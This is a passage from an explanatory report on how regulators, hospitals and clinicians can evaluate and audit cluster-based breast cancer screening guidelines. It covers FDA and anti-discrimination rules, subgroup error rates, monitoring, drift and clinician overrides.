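The FDA wants the training and test data to represent the device's intended patients, including their age, sex, race, ethnicity and severity of disease. It suggests that validation on patients from at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate, and that test data should generally come from different sites than the training data. ConfidentCare would meet neither suggestion, because Alaa and colleagues trained and tested it on patients from a single institution. The researchers who found the Chinese cervical clusters tested them in other regions, but to sell their software in the United States they would also have to explain how their patients and medical practice compare with American ones.

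The draft then calls for results by subgroup, with a confidence interval for every estimate. The subgroups should generally include sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, clinical site and equipment.

If a manufacturer makes a specific claim about performance in a subgroup, the study must include enough patients from that subgroup to support the claim statistically. Otherwise, the study needs only "reasonable numbers" of patients from each subgroup, so that the results are meaningful.

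Under this distinction, designers who promise that every cluster's false negative rate is under 10% are arguably making a specific claim about each cluster. By the earlier calculation, they could need about 180 cancers per cluster to prove it. Four clusters would need about 720 cancers, or 60,000 women at the prevalence in the UK cohort. The designers would probably make no claim about the patient groups inside each cluster, so "reasonable numbers" would be enough for those groups, even though high error rates are easiest to miss there.

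The draft includes a fictional application for software that screens for "Disease X" using a heart tracing. The maker tests it on 25,000 patients and publishes results by race. The breakdown by race works fairly well because 20% of the patients have the disease. The last column below shows what the study would contain if the disease were as rare as breast cancer in the UK cohort, assuming the same prevalence in every group.

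| Group | Patients | With disease at 20% | With disease at 1.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 18,875 | 3,775 | 227 |
| Black | 3,400 | 680 | 41 |
| Asian | 1,575 | 315 | 19 |
| Two or more races | 750 | 150 | 9 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 325 | 65 | 4 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 75 | 15 | 1 |

If the software missed 4 of the 41 cancers among Black patients, the confidence interval for its false negative rate would run from about 3% to 23%. If those patients were split into four clusters, each cluster would have about 10 of the cancers on average. The FDA's fictional table has placeholders for the intervals, so it doesn't show how wide they would be in the smallest groups.

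The example also checks the main targets only for the whole study, not for each racial group. The software must have a sensitivity (the share of ill people it detects) of at least 75%, and at least half of the people it flags must have the disease. The summary then compares the software with an older device, because manufacturers can get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. That comparison also uses overall results, so the table would not show whether the new device performed worse for one group than the old one did.

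The FDA writes that poor results in a subgroup could mean a device is unsafe for those patients and could narrow the population for which the maker may offer it. It also warns that telling users about a significant risk to a subgroup may not be enough to control that risk. By the same reasoning, a reviewer could exclude a harmed cluster from a cluster guideline, and its members would go back to the single guideline.

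Patients whom the software can't classify also need attention. Some devices discard poor-quality inputs, which may be the hardest cases, and so appear more accurate than they are. The FDA suggests recalculating the results as if the device had got every discarded case wrong. Designers could do the same for "undecidable" patients, who made up 14% of one diabetes study. Suppose 100 women have cancer, the model can't assign 14 of them to a cluster, and the guidelines miss 5 of the other 86. The false negative rate would be 6% without the undecidable women and 19% if all of them were missed. If they all get the single guideline, the true rate will be between 5% and 19%.

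#### Model cards and monitoring

The FDA recommends that manufacturers publish the demographic make-up of their training and test data. It suggests, but does not require, a model card, a short standard description of a model's purpose, data, results and known gaps. According to the fictional card, only 10% of the patients were under 40, so the results for them are less certain. A card for a cluster guideline could usefully add the number of cancers in each cluster and in each patient group inside it.

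A device's performance can also change after hospitals start using it, for example because the patients or equipment change. The FDA advises manufacturers to monitor for this, but it generally does not require a monitoring plan for devices cleared as equivalent to an older one. In the fictional example, the software recalculates its performance every six months and sends an email if the result is out of range.

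Such an alarm would work badly for a small cluster. A programme that screens 1,000 people from the cluster a year would see about six cancers in six months at the UK prevalence. If the guideline's false negative rate rose from 10% to 30%, it would have a 42% chance of missing at most one of the six. The programme would also learn of many misses only when doctors diagnosed the cancers, months or years later. Monitoring can detect a sudden failure across all clusters much sooner than a lasting problem in one.

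### Whether re-clustering makes a new device

Designers will want to update a cluster guideline as records accumulate, but a significant change to a device can require a new application to the FDA. A manufacturer can avoid this for some changes with a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews along with the original application. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely impact. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that some changes still need a new application.

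Recalculating the cluster centres from newer records changes the model, whereas sorting new patients with the frozen model does not. The designers can describe this change in advance if the features, the number of clusters and the guidelines stay the same. Their plan could require that no more than 3% of patients get a different recommendation, and that each cluster still meets its error limit in patients whose records the algorithm has not used. If an update failed either test, the old version would stay in use.

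Rerunning the whole algorithm, so that both the clusters and the decision trees can change, is much harder to fit into a plan because the designers can't describe clusters that don't exist yet or assess their impact on patients. The new run might create a cluster that gets no tests, or divide a minority differently among clusters.

A full re-clustering should probably count as a new device unless the designers can show that few recommendations change, because it can move a large share of patients to different clusters (42% in the diabetes trial ADOPT). This applies even if the manufacturer's plan describes the procedure and the tests that every result must pass. Evidence for a procedure, like ConfidentCare's 100 runs, does not show that the guideline for a particular woman's cluster is safe.

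The amount of test data limits updates in any case. Each new version needs fresh test patients, and with four clusters that could again mean 720 cancers. A programme that screens 20,000 women a year would need about three years to find that many.

Under a plan, the device must also remain safe and effective. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, plans include performance requirements and rules on labelling or notification. Software that meets the four conditions for decision support needs no plan, so its makers can re-cluster patients as often as they like without asking the FDA.

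### The duty on hospitals

A separate federal rule applies to hospitals that use a cluster guideline, even a printed one. It implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The rule, *45 C.F.R. § 92.210*, has three parts:

- A covered organisation must not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through its use of "patient care decision support tools".
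- It has an ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of these characteristics as an input.
- For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

Covered organisations include hospitals, doctors and health insurers that receive federal funds. A software company is usually not covered unless it receives such funds itself. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* (2024) explains that the definition of a tool includes non-automated ones such as triage flowcharts. *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms*, from the American health advocacy group NHeLP, confirms that the definition also includes clinical guidelines.

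| Form of the cluster guideline | FDA review | Hospital's duty under 92.210 |
|---|---|---|
| Printed flowchart for each cluster | Usually no | Yes |
| Software that uses the medical record, offers a doctor options and shows its basis | Probably not | Yes |
| The same software with its basis hidden | Yes | Yes |
| Software that reads mammograms itself | Yes | Yes |

Nearly every screening guideline uses age, so hospitals also have to identify ordinary single guidelines. The duty to identify and reduce risks would not cover a cluster model that used none of the listed characteristics, even if features such as postcode and language sorted patients almost entirely by ethnicity. The general ban on discrimination would still apply. NHeLP criticises the gap in the duty and warns that removing a protected characteristic may leave the discrimination in place. Removal can also make a tool worse, as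 it did for Black women in Kerlikowske and colleagues' advanced cancer model.

Hospitals do not have to obtain a developer's training data, but if they have reason to believe that a tool could discriminate, they should consult public sources or ask the developer. The government declined to prescribe specific ways of reducing the risk, so the rule sets no error limit and does not require hospitals to calculate false negative rates for each group. Hospitals have to work out their own methods when they audit their tools.

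Hospitals had to comply by 1 May 2025 (McDermott Will & Schulte, *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, 2025). The duties were still in the federal regulations on 8 February 2026 (*45 CFR 92.210*, 2024). The Office for Civil Rights in the US health department judges alleged violations case by case. According to Crowell & Moring, the office may consider factors such as the organisation's size and resources, whether it used the tool as the developer intended, what the developer disclosed, and whether the organisation has a process for evaluating tools. The government rejected a proposal to automatically protect hospitals that use a tool as intended.

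Enforcement that relies on complaints works well for obvious cases, such as a tool that adds points for race, but less well for a cluster guideline. A woman whose cancer the guideline missed can't tell whether it misses more cancers in her ethnic group, and nobody else can either if the hospital has never calculated the rates.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

The EU has no equivalent of the American exemption for software that lets doctors review the basis for its recommendations. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally belongs to class IIa or higher, and an independent body has to assess it before sale. For AI in such devices, the AI Act of 2024 also requires developers to use relevant and sufficiently representative data and to look for bias that could harm health or lead to discrimination.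 It allows them, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias. These duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but the EU has since moved to postpone that date.

Great Britain regulates medical devices under its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older EU law. Much decision support software falls into the lowest risk class, and its makers can declare its compliance themselves. The Equality Act 2010 goes further in requiring public bodies to consider how their decisions affect people who share a characteristic such as ethnicity, sex, age or disability. An NHS screening programme would have to do this before adopting a cluster guideline, whether as software or on paper.

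## How hospitals and clinicians audit a cluster guideline

Regulators mostly leave hospitals to judge whether a cluster guideline is safe for their own patients, although US law requires hospitals to look for tools that could discriminate. The audit starts with evidence from the developer and a trial run on local patients. The hospital then compares its clusters with the original ones and measures error rates by cluster and patient group. Before launch, it sets a rule for suspending a cluster's guideline, and after launch it keeps monitoring.

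### What to ask the developer

A hospital can't assume that anyone else has tested the software properly. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that researchers found evaluations of clinical effectiveness for only three of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the FDA. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of US hospitals adopted before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms.

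For a cluster guideline, the hospital should ask for:

- the frozen model, including the cluster centres, the scaling of each feature and the rule for missing values;
- the number of cancers and missed cancers in each cluster, and in each patient group inside it, among patients whom the algorithm had not used;
- the number of patients in each cluster who had each recommended test;
- the stability of each cluster, and the share of patients whose recommendation changes when the developer reruns the algorithm;
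- the same error rates under the single guideline that the hospital follows now;
- the usual distance between a cluster's members and its centre.

If the developer can't supply the cancer counts for a cluster, the hospital doesn't know that cluster's error rate and should keep the cluster's patients on the single guideline.

An algorithm's good results elsewhere may not carry over to a new hospital. Hourmozdi, Easton and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Performance and Potential Bias of Predictive Models*, tested four algorithms that screen heart failure patients for a form of amyloidosis, in which protein deposits stiffen the heart. One, which uses diagnosis codes from insurance claims, had an AUROC of 0.80 when its developers tested it on outside data, but 0.49, no better than chance, in the Northwestern health system in Illinois.

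### A silent run on local patients

In a silent run, the software processes current patients' data without showing its output to the staff treating them. Kelly and colleagues did this with Google's mammogram-reading system at 12 London screening sites in the winter of 2023–24. They had set the system's recall threshold using images from about 2016. In about the first two weeks, it flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. That is about 260 extra recalls among 3,678 women.

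When the researchers raised the threshold, the system's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%. The rate at the second service was still far above their target of at most two percentage points more than the human reader's.

During a silent run of cluster guidelines, the hospital should count the women with missing features and the tests that each guideline would order. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* also recommends counting "unsupported patients", meaning people unlike those the model can handle. The hospital should check its patient group labels too. In interviews with 323 patients at three Toronto hospitals, *Accuracy of preferred language data in a multi-hospital electronic health record* found that the recorded language was right for only 69% of those who preferred a language other than English. If the labels are this unreliable,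 real gaps between groups will look smaller than they are.

Hospitals have little guidance on how to run these audits. A review described in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) found that researchers vary widely in how they conduct silent trials and what they measure.

A silent run can't show what a newly recommended MRI would have found, because doctors are still following the old guideline. It also includes few cancers. In six months, a hospital that screens 20,000 women a year at a prevalence of 5 per 1,000 would see about 50. Kelly and colleagues' run included 73 cancers found at screening, and they concluded that two months of data from two services were not enough to compare patient groups.

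### Whether the local clusters match the original ones

Staff can check the sizes of the clusters without data on cancer outcomes. Suppose the developer's four clusters contained 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of women, and the local ones contain 22%, 30%, 23% and 25%. The fourth cluster, which gets the most tests, is two and a half times as large as expected. The local women may be at higher risk, or the hospital may record breast density on a different scale. Staff can compare each feature's average and share of missing values with the developer's figures. If one feature accounts for most of the shift, they should check how the hospital measures it before trusting any recommendation.

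The hospital should then check how far its patients are from their cluster centres. If 5% of the developer's patients were more than 0.45 from their centre and 20% of local patients are, the model is placing many women in clusters that don't fit them. The hospital should calculate this share separately for each patient group, because a group that was rare in the original data may make up most of the women whose clusters don't fit.

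Clusters of similar size can still differ, as the ADOPT diabetes trial showed. A hospital can cluster its own records from scratch, compare the result with the original clusters, and count how many women would get a different recommendation.

### How long one hospital would have to wait

The next step is to tabulate missed cancers by cluster and patient group. The hospital with 20,000 screens a year has about 100 cancers among them. If a minority makes up a tenth of the women and has cancer as often as the others, 10 of those cancers are in that minority. If those 10 are spread evenly over four clusters, each cluster has 2.5 a year.

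Checking a 10% error limit requires at least 29 cancers, or about 180 for a good guideline to have a strong chance of passing. The table shows how long it would take to collect them.

| | Cancers a year | Time to reach 29 | Time to reach 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All women at the hospital | 100 | 3–4 months | 1.8 years |
| One cluster | 25 | 14 months | 7 years |
| Minority, all clusters together | 10 | 3 years | 18 years |
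| Minority in one cluster | 2.5 | 12 years | 72 years |
| Minority in one cluster, 20 such hospitals | 50 | 7 months | 3.6 years |

The real wait is longer, because some missed cancers are found only two or three years after the screen. In about one year in twelve, a minority cell would contain no cancers. By the time the hospital had 29 cases, the developer would probably have replaced the guideline, and the cluster would contain different women.

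A single hospital can't solve this alone, so audits need pooled registries. The hospitals would have to use the same frozen model, the same ethnic categories and the same definition of a missed cancer. Each could send in its count of cancers and misses for every cell without sharing patient records. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a similar arrangement at two NHS trusts, where the software analysed chest X-rays locally. Hospitals would still need local monitoring, because pooled figures can hide a problem at a single hospital, such as a faulty scanner.

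### Two hospital audits

Hourmozdi and colleagues then compared error rates between ethnic groups for the three algorithms that worked. The best one, which reads ultrasound videos of the heart, missed 12% of the cases in Black patients and 17% in White patients. The researchers concluded that the risk of harm from racial bias was low.

This is reasonable for Black patients, although the 12% is about 7 of 59 cases, with an interval of roughly 5% to 23%. It is much less certain for Hispanic patients. The paper reports only that they had fewer than 10 cases, but its percentages fit 1 missed case out of 5. That gives an interval of about 1% to 72%, yet the ratio between the Hispanic and White miss rates was well within the limits of the fairness test. The test compares the ratio with a fixed threshold, so a group can pass with almost no data.

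The researchers also left out 1,432 of the 4,800 patients because at least one of the two video-reading algorithms gave no usable result. When they counted missing results as negative, the algorithms detected a smaller share of cases.

*Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit of a model at UC Davis Health in California that predicts which patients will have an emergency visit or unplanned hospital stay in the next year, so that staff can offer them help. The researchers compared the model's predictions for 114,311 patients with their actual outcomes. The table shows how often the model failed to flag patients who later had an unplanned hospital stay.

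| Patient group | Patients with a hospital stay | Share not flagged (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| White | 2,989 | 61% (59–63%) |
| Hispanic | 773 | 65% (62–68%) |
| Asian American or Pacific Islander | 546 | 70% (66–74%) |
| Black | 550 | 49% (45–53%) |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 25 | 52% (31–72%) |

The model underestimated Black patients' risk relative to White patients', even though it had the lowest false negative rate for Black patients. Among those it flagged, 34% of Black patients and 20% of White patients later had an unplanned stay. More Black patients were above the cut-off because more of them were seriously ill, and the model would have flagged still more if it had scored their risk the way it scored White patients'. An audit of a cluster guideline can miss the same problem if it checks only false negative rates.

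The hospital kept its cut-off, partly because the outreach team had limited time. It changed how staff collect data and started calling patients at different times of the month. The audit covers one period, so it can't show whether these changes narrowed the gaps. The researchers dropped 21.6% of patients because of missing values, including 14,175 with no recorded ethnicity.

### Published audit frameworks

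BE-FAIR, the framework the UC Davis team developed, has nine steps. They start with setting fairness goals and involving the affected communities, continue with breaking down the data and the model's performance by group, and end with monitoring and wider reform. Gupta and colleagues estimate that one part-time analyst can do the statistical part for a health system. For groups that are too small, they recommend sharing data with other institutions. The framework builds on the general principles for health care algorithms in *Guiding principles to address the impact of algorithm bias*.

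*From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* describes two programmes run by the American College of Radiology that give radiology departments more specific help. ARCH-AI is a quality framework for buying, using and monitoring imaging software, and Assess-AI tracks how algorithms perform in practice. A hospital could use these programmes for most of the audit, but it would still have to break the results down by cluster and decide how many cancers each cell of that breakdown needs for a reliable error rate.

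### A rule for suspending a cluster's guideline

Hospitals should agree before launch on what would make them suspend a guideline, because people may be tempted to explain away bad results once it is in use. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, a paper on prostate biopsies, suggests triggers such as a rise in missed cancers or worse results after a change of scanner or software.

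One cluster at the example hospital has about 25 cancers a year. The hospital could suspend the cluster's guideline if it misses 6 or more of the first 25. If the true miss rate were exactly 10%, this would happen by chance about 3% of the time. The rule would lead to suspension 81% of the time if the true rate were 30%, but only 38% of the time if it were 20%. It would usually catch a very bad guideline within a year or so, plus the time for missed cancers to appear, but would probably not catch a moderately bad one.

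For the minority in one cluster, two missed cancers in a year could trigger a review of those women's records. Even if the guideline missed 40% of the minority's cancers, such a review would be triggered in only about one year in four. A rule that requires proof of harm will therefore rarely protect a small group. For guidelines that remove tests, it seems wiser to set an expiry date as well. If the pooled data have not shown by then that the guideline is safe for a group, that group returns to the single guideline.

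The trigger has to be the number of cancers per 1,000 members for a cluster that gets no tests, while needless recalls matter more for a guideline that adds tests. Every rule should name the person who can suspend the guideline, and the software should be able to switch a single cluster back without affecting the others. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found little direct evidence on how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models, so hospitals have few examples to copy.

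### Quicker signals after launch

Missed cancers accumulate slowly, so hospitals also need signals that arrive sooner.

**Recall rates** are available within weeks. One cluster's minority group includes about 500 women a year. If doctors recall 20 of them (4%), the confidence interval runs from about 2.5% to 6%, so a doubling would show up within a year. But a fall in recalls may mean fewer false alarms or more missed cancers, and the recall rate alone doesn't show which. Kelly and colleagues also saw large swings from week to week, which can be mistaken for a software fault.

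**Missed follow-up** is the share of recalled women who never have the next test. It is easy to count, and it matters because an unconfirmed cancer doesn't appear in the error rate. However, problems with transport or work, or distrust, may cause it as much as the guideline does.

**Interval cancers**, which doctors diagnose between one screen and the next, are the closest measure of what the hospital wants to know. They made up about 28% of the cancers that Kelly and colleagues counted up to the next screen. At that rate, the example hospital would have about 7 a year in each cluster and fewer than one in each minority cell. Comparing clusters is also unfair to those with longer gaps between screens, because cancers have more time to appear. The hospital should count interval cancers over the same period in every cluster, such as the first 12 months after a screen. It should also use a cancer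 registry, because Kelly and colleagues found that local databases can miss some interval cancers.

Hospitals can also have radiologists re-read a random sample of the images that led to no recall, as *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests for chest X-rays. This works less well for a rare disease. If the guideline misses 10 of the hospital's 100 cancers, radiologists would have to re-read about 2,000 cleared mammograms to reach one of the missed cancers, and the cancer might not be visible on the image.

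Small but lasting changes are easier to see on a cumulative sum chart, which the FAMOS researchers used to track software output. If the expected miss rate for cancers is 10%, a simple version adds 0.9 to a running total for each cancer missed and subtracts 0.1 for each one found. The total stays around zero on average if the true miss rate is 10%, but climbs by about 5 for every 25 cancers if it is 30%.

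### How patients drift between clusters

The patients in a cluster can change even if the model and its cluster centres stay the same. As a town ages, more women will be assigned to the cluster for older patients, and a new housing estate may add many women to a cluster that used to be small.

A change in the patient population can raise a cluster's error rate even if the guideline treats any given woman the same way as before. Suppose a guideline misses 20% of cancers in dense breasts and 5% of other cancers. If a fifth of the cluster's cancers are in dense breasts, the guideline misses 8% overall. If that share rises to three fifths, it misses 14%, and the cluster, which met the 10% limit at launch, now exceeds it.

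New equipment can have the same effect. Kelly and colleagues found that Google's system recalled 10.9% of women whose images came from a newer model of mammography machine and 6.3% of those from an older one by the same manufacturer. That system doesn't form clusters, but a cluster model that uses breast density could have the same problem. Suppose two cluster centres have densities of 0.3 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the women are otherwise alike, so the boundary is at 0.5. If a new machine's readings are 0.1 higher, a woman whose density was measured at 0.45 is now measured at 0.55, and she changes clusters although her breasts are the same.

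Drift of this kind is much quicker to detect than a change in error rates. The example hospital screens about 1,670 women a month. A cluster that normally has 25% of them will have 23% to 27% in most months, so a jump to 30% would stand out almost at once. For the minority, with about 500 women every three months, the normal range is 21% to 29%. When a share moves outside its range, staff should find out which feature changed and recalculate that cluster's expected error rate. They may need to adjust the scaling for a new machine or ask the developer for an update.

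*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* warns of feedback loops once a model's output affects care. A cluster that gets fewer mammograms, for example, may come to look safer than it is.

### What a doctor can check for one patient

A doctor sees too few cancers to judge a cluster's error rate from experience. If 250 of her patients are screened each year, about 1.25 will have cancer. A guideline that misses 10% of cancers would miss one among her patients about every eight years, and a guideline that misses 30% would do so about every three years. She can, however, check whether the cluster suits each woman she sees.

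Suppose the software places a patient, Grace, in a cluster that gets a mammogram every three years. Her record is 0.30 from that cluster's centre and 0.32 from the centre of a cluster that gets one every year. The doctor should first check the recorded features, since one wrong entry in Grace's family history could change which cluster is nearer. If the record is right, the choice between the clusters is almost arbitrary, and it is safer to offer the yearly schedule.

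Another patient, Helen, is 0.70 from the nearest cluster centre, while 95% of that cluster's members are within 0.45. The cluster's error rate was measured on hardly any patients like her, so the single guideline is the better choice for her.

The distance alone doesn't show how a woman differs from her cluster. She can be 0.30 from the centre because she differs by about 0.05 on each of thirty features, or because she differs by 0.30 on one and matches on the rest. The software should therefore list the features on which she differs most from the cluster's average. Some hospitals may also be able to show the doctor similar past patients, as researchers at Great Ormond Street, a London children's hospital, did in *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*. In cancer screening, nearly all of those patients would be healthy,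 so a list of ten would help the doctor judge how well the cluster fits her, but not her risk of cancer.

The doctor should also override the recommendation when she knows something important about the patient that the model doesn't use, such as a harmful gene variant. A woman with a lump needs a diagnostic examination, whatever her cluster.

### How clinicians respond to recommendations

Overrides are a useful safeguard only if clinicians can recognise bad advice, and the evidence that they can is mixed. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians first made their own diagnosis and then saw the software's. When the two differed, they accepted the software's diagnosis 79% of the time. Their final diagnosis was right in 96% of the cases where they accepted it and 32% of those where they rejected it. Rejecting it was usually a mistake because the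 software was usually right. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study mostly of nurses, participants trusted incorrect advice less on average but still accepted half of it.

In breast screening, overruling the software can spare healthy women a recall but can also miss cancers. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, pairs of readers reviewed cases that the software or the first human reader had flagged. Their review cut the share of healthy women recalled from 11.8% to 3.2%. But they also overruled the software on 93 women who did have cancer, including 28 whose cancers appeared before the next screen and 52 whose cancers the next screen found. The readers had some reason to doubt the software, which had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases where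 the researchers knew the cancer's location.

Clinicians' responses to computer alerts differed little by patients' race and ethnicity in one large study. Viswanadham, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates*, analysed 2.85 million primary care alerts at a New York health system. Clinicians acted on 14.65% of them. The odds of action were about 2% lower for Black patients than for White patients, but race and ethnicity made no significant difference after adjustment for the type of alert and the clinician.

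The groups did get different alerts. Relative to alerts about preventive care, Black patients were less than half as likely as White patients to have an alert about medication. Some of this difference may be medically appropriate, but patients can get unequal care even when clinicians treat every alert alike, because the software determines who gets which alert. Assigning patients to clusters could have the same effect, so equal override rates don't show that a cluster guideline is fair.

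A small experiment also found no difference in how much doctors' accuracy improved with AI advice when the patient's race and sex varied. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, showed 50 doctors a video of a patient with chest pain, played by either a white man or a Black woman. After advice from GPT-4, accuracy rose by about 18 percentage points for both patients, from 47% to 65% for the man and from 63% to 80% for the woman. With only 25 doctors in each group and a single case, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

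Each hospital should therefore count its own overrides by cluster and patient group, record the reason for each one, and count those that add a test separately from those that remove one. If doctors often give mammograms to White women in a no-test cluster but rarely to minority women in the same cluster, the two groups are in practice following different guidelines. A falling override rate isn't necessarily a good sign. In the FAMOS study, agreement between clinicians and the software stayed level at one trust and rose at the other. The rise could mean that clinicians had learned when to trust the software or that they had stopped checking it. To find out which, a hospital can have a second doctor review a sample of cases in which clinicians accepted the software's advice, without showing that doctor the advice.
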